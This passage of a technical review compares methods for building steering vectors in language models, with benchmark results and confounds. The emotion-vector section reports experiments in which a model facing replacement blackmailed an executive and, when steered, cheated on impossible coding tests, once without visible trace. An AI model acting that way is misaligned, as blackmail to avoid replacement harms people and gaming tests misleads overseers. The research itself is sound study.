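The difference in means ranks the dialogue feature first because its values are large, and ranks "Blackbeard" above pirate speech because of only four texts. Dividing the difference by the spread (the square root of the average variance of the two sets) corrects both mistakes. Discarding features that fire in fewer than 5% of the target texts would remove "Blackbeard" but not dialogue.

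The last column is Morise's score, which considers only whether a feature fires. It measures how much that reveals about which set a text came from. If the feature fires in a share p of the target texts and q of the reference texts, the score is

H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the rates are equal and 1 when the feature fires in every target text and in no reference text.

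None of the three rules in the table removes the confound, because ships score higher than pirate speech on all of them. But the dictionary lists ships as a separate feature, so someone who reads the descriptions can leave it out, which isn't possible with a mean difference.

Morise also uses the divergence to combine features. The algorithm adds one feature at a time, choosing whichever brings the predicted firing rates of steered text closest to those of the target set. It rejects features that would move the rates too far from those of general text. In the test, Llama 3.1 8B was steered to ask one of seven kinds of question about a topic, such as a question about causes, evidence or alternatives. None of these kinds has an opposite, so a mix of examples from all seven served as the general text. At the best steering strengths, a language model judge recognised the intended kind in more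 than 90% of questions for four of the seven kinds, and in about 60% to 70% for the other three.

Jørgensen and Hansen use the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts as labels. For each tag, they look for a feature that fires often in posts with the tag and rarely in other posts. Their score combines precision and recall, adjusted as if only one post in a thousand had the tag. For a tag that is on 1% of posts, this adjustment makes a false positive count about ten times as much as usual. They ignore tags with fewer than 50 posts, because a good match on so few posts may be luck.

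The choice of forum also determines what the concept is compared against. In the sports forum, a feature has to separate baseball from other sports to match the "baseball" tag, while in a general collection, a feature for sport in general might score well.

### Reading a feature and changing the output

These rules find features that accompany a concept, but steering needs features that affect what the model writes. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured the gap in four models on tasks such as naming a country's capital. They predicted the effect of changing a feature from a gradient:

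effect ≈ Δ · ∇F

Here Δ is the change made to the activation, F is the log-probability of the answer, and ∇F is the rate at which F changes with each number in the activation. One backward pass through the model computes ∇F for a prompt.

When the researchers switched off single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of the cases where anything changed. A linear probe's coefficients did so in only 17% to 35%, partly because the probe used only the last token and many features were active on earlier ones. For example, when Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the feature ranked first by association barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

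Gradients also helped to choose features for steering. In 28 comparisons, ranking by gradient put the feature with the largest steering effect first 16 times, while ranking by association did so three times and ranking by probe coefficient once. Gradients predict a feature's effect only for moderate changes, and the prediction failed for most features at five times their highest normal value. The method also needs a measurable output. A question about Turkey has a known answer, but for a pirate accent someone would have to decide which words count.

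Other selection rules use an "output score", which measures a feature's causal effect on the model's predictions. Jørgensen and Hansen use one as a filter. The evidence for it is mixed. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a filter based on both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. This filter beat the output score by 30.5% on a measure that combines steering quality with the share of features kept. It beat using no filter by 23.2%, so the output score did slightly worse than no filter. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that selecting features by how they change the model's confidence in the next token also worked better than the output score in all three models tested.

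Features also need different steering strengths. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that a feature whose direction has many close neighbours in the dictionary takes effect at a lower strength than an isolated one, probably because adding its direction also pushes partly along the neighbours' directions. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore tune the strength separately for each feature.

### When no single feature fits

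A dictionary can split one concept into several features that activate together. Guo and colleagues give a minimal example in which two coordinates always have the same value, but the model's output depends only on the second. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, yet steering with it doesn't change the output. Comparing activations can't show which coordinate affects the output.

In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep many features at once for complex behaviours. They rank features by the absolute difference in means, set all but the top k to zero, rebuild the activations, and compute an ordinary mean difference from them. In Llama 3.1 8B, they keep between 1,000 and 10,000 of 131,072 features for concepts such as sycophancy and corrigibility.

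Steering with the filtered vectors was somewhat more successful. For a tendency to coordinate with other AI systems, the vector with 1,000 features raised the share of responses matching the target by 46 percentage points over no steering, compared with 38 for the ordinary mean difference. But no number of features (k) was best for every concept. For corrigibility, the gain was 18 points with 1,000 features, 10 with 2,000 or 5,000, and 16 with 10,000, compared with 14 for the ordinary mean difference. Differences this small could easily be noise, because each test used 50 prompts and a single response changes the result by two points.

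Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that the concept may also be missing from the dictionary. Clamping can't help then, because it changes only the part of the activation that the dictionary describes. Zhao and colleagues avoid part of this problem by adding the rest of the activation back before computing their vector.

### Splitting a steering vector into its parts

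Another option is to train a small dictionary on the contrast itself. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, do this in four steps:

1. Record the activation of every response token in the target and reference sets. Pair each target activation with the most similar reference activation in its batch, and subtract.

2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has only 16 features, about four of which are active for each difference, and its decoder has no constant term. Each difference is therefore approximately a sum of the 16 directions with weights of zero or more.

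3. Steer the model with each direction, and have a language model describe how the answers change.

4. Keep the directions whose descriptions are relevant to the target set, match the steered answers on new instructions, and don't repeat one another.

If w_k is direction k and f̄_k its average weight, the average difference is approximately

v ≈ Σ_k f̄_k w_k

which lists the ingredients of the mixed vector. The sum may differ a little from the ordinary mean difference, because the pairing can use the same reference activation many times.

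The researchers contrasted answers to medical research questions with answers to everyday instructions. In a late layer of Qwen2.5 7B, four directions remained, representing cell signalling, medical treatment, diseases, and describing a topic in terms of studies and findings. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the remaining directions represented frequent use of the word "patients". The medical vector therefore combined medical content with a writing style and the frequent use of one word, neither of which would have been visible in the averaged vector.

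To test whether the parts of the medical mean difference were purer than the whole vector, the researchers used each vector to steer answers to 128 instructions and had a judge name the main concept it introduced. They then measured how similar these descriptions were. In the four combinations of model and layer, the average similarity was 0.14 to 0.21 for the whole vector and 0.33 to 0.46 for its parts.

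A second contrast, between unsafe and safe answers, gave a similar result in three of four combinations. In the fourth, the mean difference scored 0.50 and its parts averaged 0.44, because the mean difference was almost entirely about cyberattacks. The unsafe vectors also contained parts that worked against their intended effect, and projecting out one of these parts made the vectors clearly stronger in the earlier of the two layers.

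Part of the dictionary's advantage comes from the filter in the last step, which favours consistent directions. When the researchers applied the same filter to randomly chosen differences, fewer relevant directions passed, and in most settings these were less consistent than the dictionary's. The dictionary itself therefore accounts for some of the advantage. It still depends on the contrast set, and it can only separate components that vary from example to example.

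### Fitting a vector to target texts

An optimised vector skips the comparison of activations. Wu and colleagues' version for AxBench looks for the vector v that makes the target responses as likely as possible:

maximise Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; h + v)

Here x is the instruction, yₜ is the t-th token of the target response, and h + v means that the model runs with v added to its activations. Gradient descent changes only v, not the model's weights. The formula contains no reference text.

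A reference appears in the gradient, however. Suppose v starts at zero. The first training step then points in the direction

Σₜ Jₜᵀ(eₜ − pₜ)

where eₜ has a 1 for the token in the target text and a 0 for every other token, pₜ is the list of probabilities that the unsteered model gives, and Jₜ records how the scores of all possible next tokens respond to v. This is again a target minus a reference, and the reference is the model's own prediction. If the model gave "Arr" a probability of 0.01, the gap for that token is 0.99. If it gave "the" a probability of 0.95, the gap is only 0.05.

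If the target texts were random samples of the model's own answers, these gaps would cancel on average and there would be nothing to learn. Otherwise, everything in the texts that the model wouldn't have predicted contributes to the vector. That includes the concept, but also the writer's style and favourite words, and even the length of the texts, because the marker that ends a response is also a token to predict.

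### Evidence that the vector encodes more than the concept

The clearest evidence shows that a single vector can store the wording of a passage. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) recounts the original definition, under which a vector counted as a steering vector for a text only if adding it made the model write exactly that text. Training a vector on dozens of texts makes it less likely to store the wording of any one of them, since it can't reproduce them all, but it can still pick up words the texts share.

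Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, saw signs of this when they raised the steering strength too far. Vectors trained with the objective above tended to make the model repeat single tokens or short phrases, while vectors trained on preferences, a method they call RePS, produced coherent phrases. They infer that the first kind works more at the level of individual words.

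Style is also a plausible confound, because GPT-4o mini wrote the AxBench target texts rather than the steered model. In one printed example, the instruction is a request for minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire* and the concept is online gambling. The target answer is a flowing paragraph in which fortunes "flip faster than a deck of cards", while the model's ordinary answer is a plain list. In another, the target answer compares a fixed asset in finance to a protein. A vector fitted to such answers could easily encode elaborate comparisons along with gambling or biochemistry, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

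The evidence on length is indirect. In the RePS experiments, leaving the end marker out of the training texts raised the steering scores, perhaps because the judges preferred longer answers. However, optimised vectors also introduce their concepts into answers to new instructions, so they don't just memorise the training texts. The argument about vocabulary therefore has some support. The arguments about style and length follow from the training objective but still need a direct test. One test would be to train the vectors on texts that the model being steered wrote from a prompt, and check whether the steered answers become less wordy or ornate.

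### ReFT-r1: detecting and steering with one vector

This objective does not require an optimised vector to detect the concept. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with AxBench, adds that requirement by using one vector w, of length 1, both to detect the concept and to steer toward it. During training, it gives each token a score of max(0, h · w), where h is the token's activation. It then averages the k highest scores in the text and adds w multiplied by that average to every token's activation. If the scores are 6, 4, 1 and 0 and k is 2, the average is 5, so each activation h becomes h + 5w.

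Training then maximises the probability of the response minus a penalty of λ times the sum of the scores outside the top k. In the example that sum is 1. The penalty favours a w that responds strongly to a few tokens and hardly at all to the rest. If w detects nothing in a text, the average is 0 and the model runs unchanged, so w must detect something in the text to raise the probability of the target response.

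ReFT-r1 uses one vector for both detection and control, which addresses the gap Galeone and colleagues found between the two. It did well at both tasks on AxBench. But its training objective still uses the model's own predictions as an implicit reference, and using one vector for both tasks doesn't remove the style of the target texts. If those texts are flowery, the vector could both detect and produce flowery prose.

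After training, the user steers by adding w at a chosen strength, and finding a strength that works well takes many trial responses. Bao and colleagues avoid the search by training the strength together with the direction. They also add the vector to only a few prompt tokens, so it affects the response only through how the model processes those tokens.

### Training on preferences

Preference-based objectives bring the hidden reference into the open. Each training example consists of an instruction, a response yᶜ that contains the concept, and the model's ordinary response y. BiPO, an earlier method that Wu, Yu and colleagues compare with their own, computes

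D = log[P_v(yᶜ) / P(yᶜ)] − log[P_v(y) / P(y)]

where P_v is a probability with steering and P one without. Training makes D large when the vector is added and very negative when it is subtracted. If steering makes yᶜ ten times as likely and y half as likely, D is log 10 + log 2, or about 3.

BiPO treats the concept as two-poled, because adding and subtracting the vector should have opposite effects. RePS does not. For positive steering, it compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses, which reduces the influence of length, and it gives more weight to yᶜ when the unsteered model finds that response unlikely. For the negative direction, it removes the concept from the activation instead of subtracting the vector:

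h' = h − max(0, h · v) v / |v|²

This operation removes an activation's component along v only if that component is positive, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. It resembles clamping a feature to zero, and it suits a concept such as gambling, where the opposite of mentioning it is not mentioning it.

On AxBench, RePS vectors scored far higher than BiPO vectors. The researchers suspect that BiPO keeps the steered model too close to the original, which makes it harder to produce behaviour the original would almost never show, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming. Using the same instruction for both responses cancels out the instruction's topic, but the difference in who wrote the responses remains.

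### From a vector back to a prompt

A prompt can also produce the effect of a steering vector. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) searches for a string of tokens that, when placed after a user's request, gives the model nearly the same activations as a steering vector. The test case is answering in German, which has no opposite, though English is the natural point of comparison for a model that would otherwise answer in English.

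The procedure first computes the mean difference between activations on German and English texts at four layers. It adds this vector at the fixed formatting tokens between the request and the reply, and records the resulting activations. It then starts from a 20-token suffix ("x x x …"). At each of 250 steps, it uses gradients to propose single-token replacements and keeps the suffix whose activations have the smallest squared distance to the recorded ones.

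With a separate suffix for each of 30 requests, Gemma 2 2B answered in German 86.7% of the time, close to the 90% that the vector achieved at the same positions. Qwen3 1.7B did so 96.7% of the time. A single suffix trained on 20 requests worked on 73% of new requests in Gemma 2 2B, but when transferred to the larger Gemma 2 9B, it worked on only 5% of the training requests. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the suffix as readable text halfway through the search, success on new requests rose to 96.7% in the 2B model and 100% in the 9B model.

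The method still depends on a reference, because the vector it imitates already contains one. If the German examples were also more formal than the English ones, the suffix would probably reproduce that formality. But this confound might be easier to notice in a readable suffix than in the vector's 4,096 numbers.

### AntiPaSTO: starting from two words

AntiPaSTO combines a contrast with optimisation and needs only two words from its user, "honest" and "dishonest". It inserts them into 800 pairs of otherwise identical prompts, such as "You are honest. The sky is blue." and "You are dishonest. The sky is blue." Before the model writes anything, the method records the activation at the last token of each prompt and, within each pair, subtracts the dishonest activation from the honest one. The differences give a reference direction d.

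Other methods would add d to the activations. AntiPaSTO instead trains a small adjustment to the model's weights, with a setting that can be turned to +1 or −1. Let δ₊ and δ₋ be the shifts in activation that the two settings cause. Training lowers the product

cos(δ₊, d) × cos(δ₋, d)

If the cosines are 0.8 and −0.6, the product is −0.48 and the settings have opposite effects. If both are 0.8, the product is 0.64, so both settings move the model in the same direction. A negative product doesn't show which setting makes the model more honest, so a further condition requires the probability of honest answers to rise at +1 and fall at −1. Another condition limits how far the model's predictions may change, to keep the text coherent.

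On 1,360 moral dilemmas that were not in the training data, the adjustment changed about 30% of Gemma 3 1B's honesty-related answers in the intended direction and 2% in the wrong direction. It also changed 2% of the answers to unrelated questions. A steering vector computed from mean differences changed no answers. Results varied considerably with the random starting point, and the method has been tried only on honesty.

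Its training repeatedly produced dimensions that made the model more honest or more dishonest, but rarely one that increased honesty in one direction and dishonesty in the other. Although "honest" and "dishonest" are clear antonyms, the model may not store them as opposite ends of a single dimension.

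## How the four methods compare when tested side by side

Researchers often test a new steering method on their own concepts and prompts, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. AxBench tests mean differences, probes, dictionary features and optimised vectors on the same 500 concepts, with the same examples and judge. Its results are the usual starting point for comparing the four methods, and they led to a dispute about sparse autoencoders.

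### AxBench's results

Wu and colleagues ran the benchmark at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The table gives averages over the four settings.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, three versions | not tested | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, an optimised vector that must also detect the concept | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
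| Dictionary feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component of the target set | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Plain optimised vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Classifier that only counts words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Prompting steered better than any vector, and its lead grew with model size. At the earlier layer tested in each model, prompting scored 0.698 to ReFT-r1's 0.633 in the 2B model, and 1.075 to 0.630 in the 9B model.

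The mean difference and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference steered more than twice as well. Wu and colleagues scaled both vectors to a length of 1 and tuned the steering strength for each concept, so vector length probably doesn't explain the gap. The result agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for detecting a concept differs from the best direction for steering toward it.

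Optimised vectors had both the highest and the lowest steering scores. The plain version, which only makes the target responses more likely, hardly worked. It was the only vector whose length Wu and colleagues didn't fix, so the strengths they tried may have suited it badly.

The classifier in the last row counts words without using activations, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.914, even though the test includes texts that use related words in a different sense. A vector can therefore score well on AxBench's detection test by detecting the vocabulary that GPT-4o mini uses for a concept.

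### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

The AxBench paper concludes that sparse autoencoders are not competitive for either detection or steering. In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied that the benchmark had underrated sparse autoencoders. Using their own choice of features to steer Gemma 2 9B, they came close to AxBench's score of about 0.59 for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model's weights. Sparse autoencoders had scored less than 0.2 on that model in AxBench. Prompting still did better than both methods.

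| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 automatic descriptions of dictionary features, sampled at random | Tags on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums |
| Choice of feature | The feature with that description, or the best detector on 144 examples | The 50 best matches between features and tags |
| Intervention | Adding the feature's direction | Clamping the feature to a fixed value |
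| Strength | 14 values, chosen on five instructions and graded on five others | 20 values, chosen by cross-validation on 20 instructions |

Jørgensen and Hansen overstate the difference in how strength was tuned. They write that AxBench used one strength for every feature, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a separate strength for each concept. Clamping doesn't explain the improvement either, because when Wu and colleagues tried it, the average score fell from 0.165 to 0.088.

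A control experiment suggests that the difference in scores comes from the choice of features and concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen ran 100 random features, with their automatic descriptions, through the new procedure. The scores were close to AxBench's, so the new intervention and tuning made little difference by themselves. The selected features also steered better than random ones when the judge used their old descriptions, which suggests that the selection finds features that are easier to steer with.

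However, this selection also determines which concepts are tested. AxBench starts with a concept and measures how well a feature can produce it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start with thousands of features and many tags and keep the pairs that match best. Someone who needs a pirate accent can't switch to another concept, such as baseball, just because the dictionary has a better feature for it.

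The tags may also be easier concepts, since prompting scored higher on them too. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between prompting and dictionary steering also narrowed on the rating for whether the concept appears. But the comparison with LoRA is uncertain because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Scores on this benchmark don't transfer well between studies. For example, the ordinary mean difference scored 0.32 and 0.16 at the two layers of Gemma 2 9B in AxBench, but 0.48 in the later study by Xenos and colleagues.

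AxBench shows that a feature chosen by its automatic description usually steers poorly. The reply shows that in Gemma, some features steer well and researchers can find them using labelled text. The same approach failed in Llama 3.1 8B. Neither study shows that a dictionary has a good feature for a concept chosen in advance.

### Dictionary features against mean differences

Which of the two methods works better depends on the task. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared the mean difference with single dictionary features in Gemma 2 9B. The target prompts contained a formatting instruction, and the reference prompts were the same without it. Xie then removed the instruction and measured how often steering alone produced the format:

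| Format | Mean difference | Best single feature | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 97.6% | 43.9% | not given |
| All lower case | 95.6% | 92.2% | 80.0% |
| All capitals | 65.5% | 81.6% | 70.1% |

The mean difference and the single feature did about equally well in most cases at making the model answer in ten other languages. When the instruction was to include a particular word, the same features were active with and without the instruction, so there was no feature to choose. JSON output may need more than one feature, and a mean difference can combine several. The feature that worked best for capitals was automatically described as "rules and conditions in user agreements". Contracts often contain passages in capitals, so this feature could also make a reply sound legal, but the capitals test wouldn't detect that.

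Xie tested whether an opening word alone could match the effect of steering on mathematics problems. The target prompts contained eight worked solutions and the reference prompts contained none, so the vector should have represented step-by-step reasoning. Adding it to Gemma 2 9B raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 22.4% to 58.7%. But the steered answers consistently began with "First", and simply starting the answer with that word gave 58.2%. On SVAMP, another problem set, the vector lowered accuracy from 64.7% to 56.0%, and the word lowered it to 57.4%. The vector may have done little more than supply an opening word. The best dictionary feature had the same weakness, since it reached 52.2% on GSM8K and starting the answer with "to" reached 51.6%.

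*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) used AION-1, a non-language model that estimates properties of galaxies, to test whether results like these depend on the particular dictionary. One of the model's inputs is a mask that marks where survey software found an object. Moving the mask by 25 pixels typically changes the estimated brightness by 79%, even though the image is unchanged. Kendiukhov built vectors from activations with the true mask and with the displaced one, and measured how much of the lost brightness each restored.

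The mean difference restored 64.3%, compared with 13.4% for a random vector of the same length. Vectors built from 15 sparse autoencoders restored 26.0% to 74.7%, and only two did better than the mean difference. Principal components restored 68.1% to 73.4%. The contrast suited these simpler methods because the two sets differed only in the mask.

Retraining a dictionary of the same size from a different random start changed the result by as much as 18.4 percentage points. The dictionary that reconstructed activations most accurately restored only 53.5%, so reconstruction accuracy did not predict how well a dictionary steered. Both sides of the AxBench dispute used published dictionaries and didn't vary the random start. If language models are like AION-1 in this respect, some of the disagreement between the two sides could be due to chance differences in how their dictionaries were trained.

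### Where the activations come from

The choice of token can matter more than the choice between averaging and classifying. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested 512 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, covering fears, places that someone loves, famous people, kinds of expert, and moods. Each contrast set contained 400 prompts, each a request for thoughts on a statement such as "Life is what you make of it". Half of the prompts began with an extra instruction, such as to personify someone who is afraid of marriage.

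Every prompt ends with the same few formatting tokens, and earlier work took the activations at every layer from just one of them. For fears, steering with the mean difference succeeded 72.5% of the time when the activations came from the marker that opens the reply's header, and 5.9% when they came from the marker that closes it. For moods, the closing marker worked much better.

Attention lets a token take in information from earlier tokens, giving each one a weight. For each layer, the new method picks the formatting token that gives the most weight to the extra instruction. It also labels each target example with the total weight that this token gives to the instruction, instead of labelling every target example 1. This accounts for prompts where the instruction had little effect. A fear of snakes, for example, might barely affect someone's answer to a question about the colour of the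 sky.

| How the vector is computed | Closing marker at every layer | Token chosen by attention | With attention as the label too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 42.1% | 74.4% | not applicable |
| Logistic regression | 44.6% | 69.7% | not reported |
| Linear regression | 40.2% | 50.8% | 83.5% |
| Recursive feature machine | 49.3% | 78.2% | 94.8% |

The last row is a nonlinear classifier, and its vector is the direction its predictions are most sensitive to. With the closing marker, the four methods are within about nine points of each other. Changing the token improved three of them by 25 to 32 points, so a comparison that uses the same token for every method can mostly reflect which method suits that token.

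The 94.8% comes from a lenient test. For each concept, the steered model answered five questions in 20 words or less, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed the concept. A question counted as a success if any of up to ten steering strengths worked. If six strengths each had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. The lower scores in the table come from similarly lenient tests, and the older labels scored almost the same when given the same range of strengths, so the improvement in this model is probably real. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, the new labels did worse than the old ones with 400 prompts (72.5% against 83.0%) and about equally well with 1,200.

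Some of the failures suggest that the vectors contained fear or role-playing in general. With the older labels, a vector for fear of mushrooms produced a nightmare about a snake, and one for fear of bathing produced a fear of small spaces. A vector for a behavioural economist made the model call itself a cognitive psychologist. The reference prompts contained no fear or role-playing, so subtracting them could not remove either from the vectors. Subtracting the grand mean of all the fears might cancel what the fears share, but Davarmanesh and colleagues did not test this.

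### Measuring what else changes

A steering test can measure whether the concept appears, whether the text stays good, or whether anything else changes. Davarmanesh and colleagues measured only the first, while AxBench measures the first two. Xie's mathematics scores capture some harm to quality, since a ruined answer is usually wrong. Only the third measurement tests directly for confounds, and none of these language comparisons made it systematically.

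One of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples shows why the AxBench ratings are not enough. With the "alcohol" feature active, the model gave the French for "good evening" and then warned that excessive drinking can be harmful. The judge rated the answer 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. If the feature mainly produces health warnings, it would be a poor choice for an assistant that recommends cocktails, but it would still get full marks for the concept.

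SwordBench measures other changes, but only in image models and only for deleting a concept. Zaigrajew and colleagues delete a concept from images that lack it and measure how much accuracy the model loses on another task, such as recognising male faces. They call this loss collateral damage.

A second measure, cross-concept robustness, is how well a vector still detects its own concept when the other concepts' vectors are deleted one at a time. If deleting "bald" lowers the AUROC for "smiling" from 0.90 to 0.72, the ratio is 0.80, and the score is the lowest such ratio. On the face photographs, the score averaged 0.97 for the linear support vector machine and 0.82 for the mean difference.

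Detection scores didn't predict collateral damage. AurA weights each coordinate by how well that coordinate alone separates the two sets. It had the same AUROC as the mean difference on the face photographs, 0.83. But it caused only 0.62 percentage points of damage, compared with 15.3 for the mean difference. AurA also removed the effect of one of the two watermarks as well as the mean difference did, so its low damage wasn't simply a result of being ineffective.

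Using a sparse autoencoder's dictionary didn't prevent the damage either. The mean difference computed from all of its features caused 16.2 points of damage on the faces, while keeping only 16 features chosen with a probe caused 0.42. But a method that causes little damage may also remove less of the concept. On the watermark tests, the 16 features left about two thirds of the watermark's effect in place, while the ordinary mean difference left less than a fifth.

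The mean difference caused almost no collateral damage on the watermark tests, at most 0.08 points. The watermark examples were matched pairs, while the face photographs were unmatched. This is consistent with most of the damage coming from the contrast set rather than from averaging itself, although the tasks also differed.

SwordBench doesn't test optimised vectors, and deleting a direction from an image's activation is simpler than adding one while a model writes. A similar language test could use AxBench's concepts. After steering towards one concept, the judge would also rate the answers for a sample of the other 499 concepts, and for length and tone.

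### Four families and their confounds

In the table, "measured" means the problem appeared, or the check worked, in an experiment on a trained model. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the method works or from made-up examples, and has not yet been tested directly. The data and reference columns describe the methods themselves.

| Family | Data needed | Reference | Most exposed to | Check that reveals it |
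|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Target and reference examples, often a hundred or more of each | Explicit | A topic or trait that is more common in one set (measured) | Steer inputs that lack the concept and see what else changes (measured) |
| Probe | The same examples with labels | Explicit | A shortcut that nearly always accompanies the concept and hardly varies (inferred) | Score texts that have the shortcut but not the concept (inferred) |
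| Dictionary feature | Plenty of unlabelled text to train the dictionary, then descriptions or labelled examples to choose a feature | Implicit in training, explicit if labelled examples choose the feature | A feature that accompanies the concept but doesn't produce it (measured) | Steer with the feature alone and compare the effect with its description (measured) |
| Optimised vector | Target responses, plus ordinary responses for preference training | The model's own predictions, or explicit in preference training | The writer's style, favourite words and response length (inferred) | Retrain on texts written by the model being steered and compare the answers (inferred) |

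## Concepts with degrees or with many values

In most experiments so far, the goal is to turn a concept on. They rarely show how a model behaves when a vector pushes it away from one of many genres or emotions, or how to reach a moderate level of a concept such as confidence.

### Where "away" leads

Take a concept with K values, such as K story genres, and let μₖ be the average activation for value k. Its displacement from the grand mean μ_G is δₖ = μₖ − μ_G. Since μ_G is the sum of the averages divided by K, the displacements cancel:

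Σₖ δₖ = Σₖ μₖ − Kμ_G = 0

Moving the displacement of one value t to the other side gives

−δₜ = Σₖ≠ₜ δₖ

So subtracting the fantasy vector is the same as adding the vectors for every other genre on the list. It pushes the model towards the average of those genres, which may not resemble any real genre.

A made-up example with three emotions shows how the reference changes the result. The first coordinate is pleasantness and the second is intensity, with joy at (4, 2), anger at (−3, 4) and sadness at (−4, −3). Their grand mean is (−1, 1).

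| Subtracted from joy | Resulting vector | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| sadness (pairwise) | (8, 5) | more pleasant and much more intense |
| anger (pairwise) | (7, −2) | more pleasant and calmer |
| average of anger and sadness (one against the rest) | (7.5, 1.5) | mostly more pleasant |
| grand mean | (5, 1) | the same direction, two thirds as long |

A pairwise vector is therefore suitable when the starting emotion is known, as with sad text, and a grand-mean vector is suitable when it is unknown. A one-against-rest vector has the same direction as the grand-mean vector only if the other emotions have equal weight. If the reference set held nine angry texts for every sad one, the one-against-rest vector for joy would be close to joy minus anger.

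Subtracting the grand-mean vector for sadness adds (3, 4), the sum of the vectors for joy (5, 1) and anger (−2, 3). The text becomes more pleasant but also more agitated, and the added vector has a cosine similarity of 0.33 with the anger vector.

The cancellation also affects how opposed the vectors look. If K displacements are equally long and equally far apart, the cosine between any two is −1/(K − 1). This is −0.5 for three values and −1 for two, even if the two values are unrelated. A negative cosine between vectors from a short list is therefore weak evidence that the model treats the concepts as opposites.

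### 171 emotions in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built grand-mean vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model itself wrote the target texts, 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, with a character who felt that emotion. The researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over each emotion's stories and subtracted the mean across emotions. Because every emotion had the same topics, the topics' effects should largely cancel.

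Some of the vectors still responded to things other than emotion, so the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the principal components that explained half the variance there, and projected them out of every vector. This removes many directions unrelated to emotion without anyone having to identify them individually. The main findings also held without this step.

Similar emotions had similar vectors, while the vectors for joy and sadness had a negative cosine. Subtracting the mean of all 171 emotion vectors contributes almost nothing to that negative value. The direction along which the vectors varied most accounted for 26% of the variance and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness, for the 45 emotions that had ratings. The next direction accounted for 15% and correlated at 0.66 with ratings of intensity. The remaining 59% of the variance lies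 in other directions, so the model distinguishes emotions by much more than pleasantness and intensity.

The vectors also changed the model's behaviour. In one test, the model worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive with influence over its planned replacement was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at 0.05 times the typical activation length raised this to 72%, and subtracting the "calm" vector at the same strength raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" lowered it to 0%. Adding "happy" and adding "sad" both made blackmail less common, so pleasantness alone doesn't determine the behaviour.

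In another test, the model had to write code to pass tests that no honest solution could pass. Increasing the steering strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In one printed example, the steered model cheated without any sign of desperation in its text, so a judge who rated only how desperate the text sounded would have missed the effect.

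Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, built vectors for the same 171 emotions in Llama 3.1 8B. These vectors also detected emotions that a text only implied, and their activation correlated with the model's stated preferences. The basic findings are therefore not specific to Claude.

### Do categories have a shape of their own?

Three values that don't lie on a line form a triangle, and four can form a tetrahedron. Such a shape is called a simplex, and one with K corners spans K − 1 dimensions. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argue that models represent a set of categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish as a simplex. In their account, "is an animal" has its own vector, with a meaningful length, and needs no opposite. They also predict that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the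 step from "animal" to "mammal", so steering from reptiles to mammals would leave the text equally about animals. They tested these predictions in Gemma with 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeats the analysis with nonsense categories made of unrelated objects, and with random numbers in place of the model's learned output vectors. The same shapes appeared both times. A few random points in 2,048 dimensions almost always form a simplex, just as three random points on paper almost always form a triangle. The right angles can be explained more simply by whitening, which Park and colleagues apply before measuring angles. Whitening rescales the space so that the output vectors vary equally in every direction, which makes most vectors nearly perpendicular. Even joy and sadness then look unrelated instead of opposed.

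A simplex is therefore not evidence that the model treats a group of concepts as a category. The fact that the displacements cancel is still useful, because it follows from the definition of an average and holds for any group. But anyone testing whether two concepts are opposites shouldn't whiten the activations first.

### Several values at once

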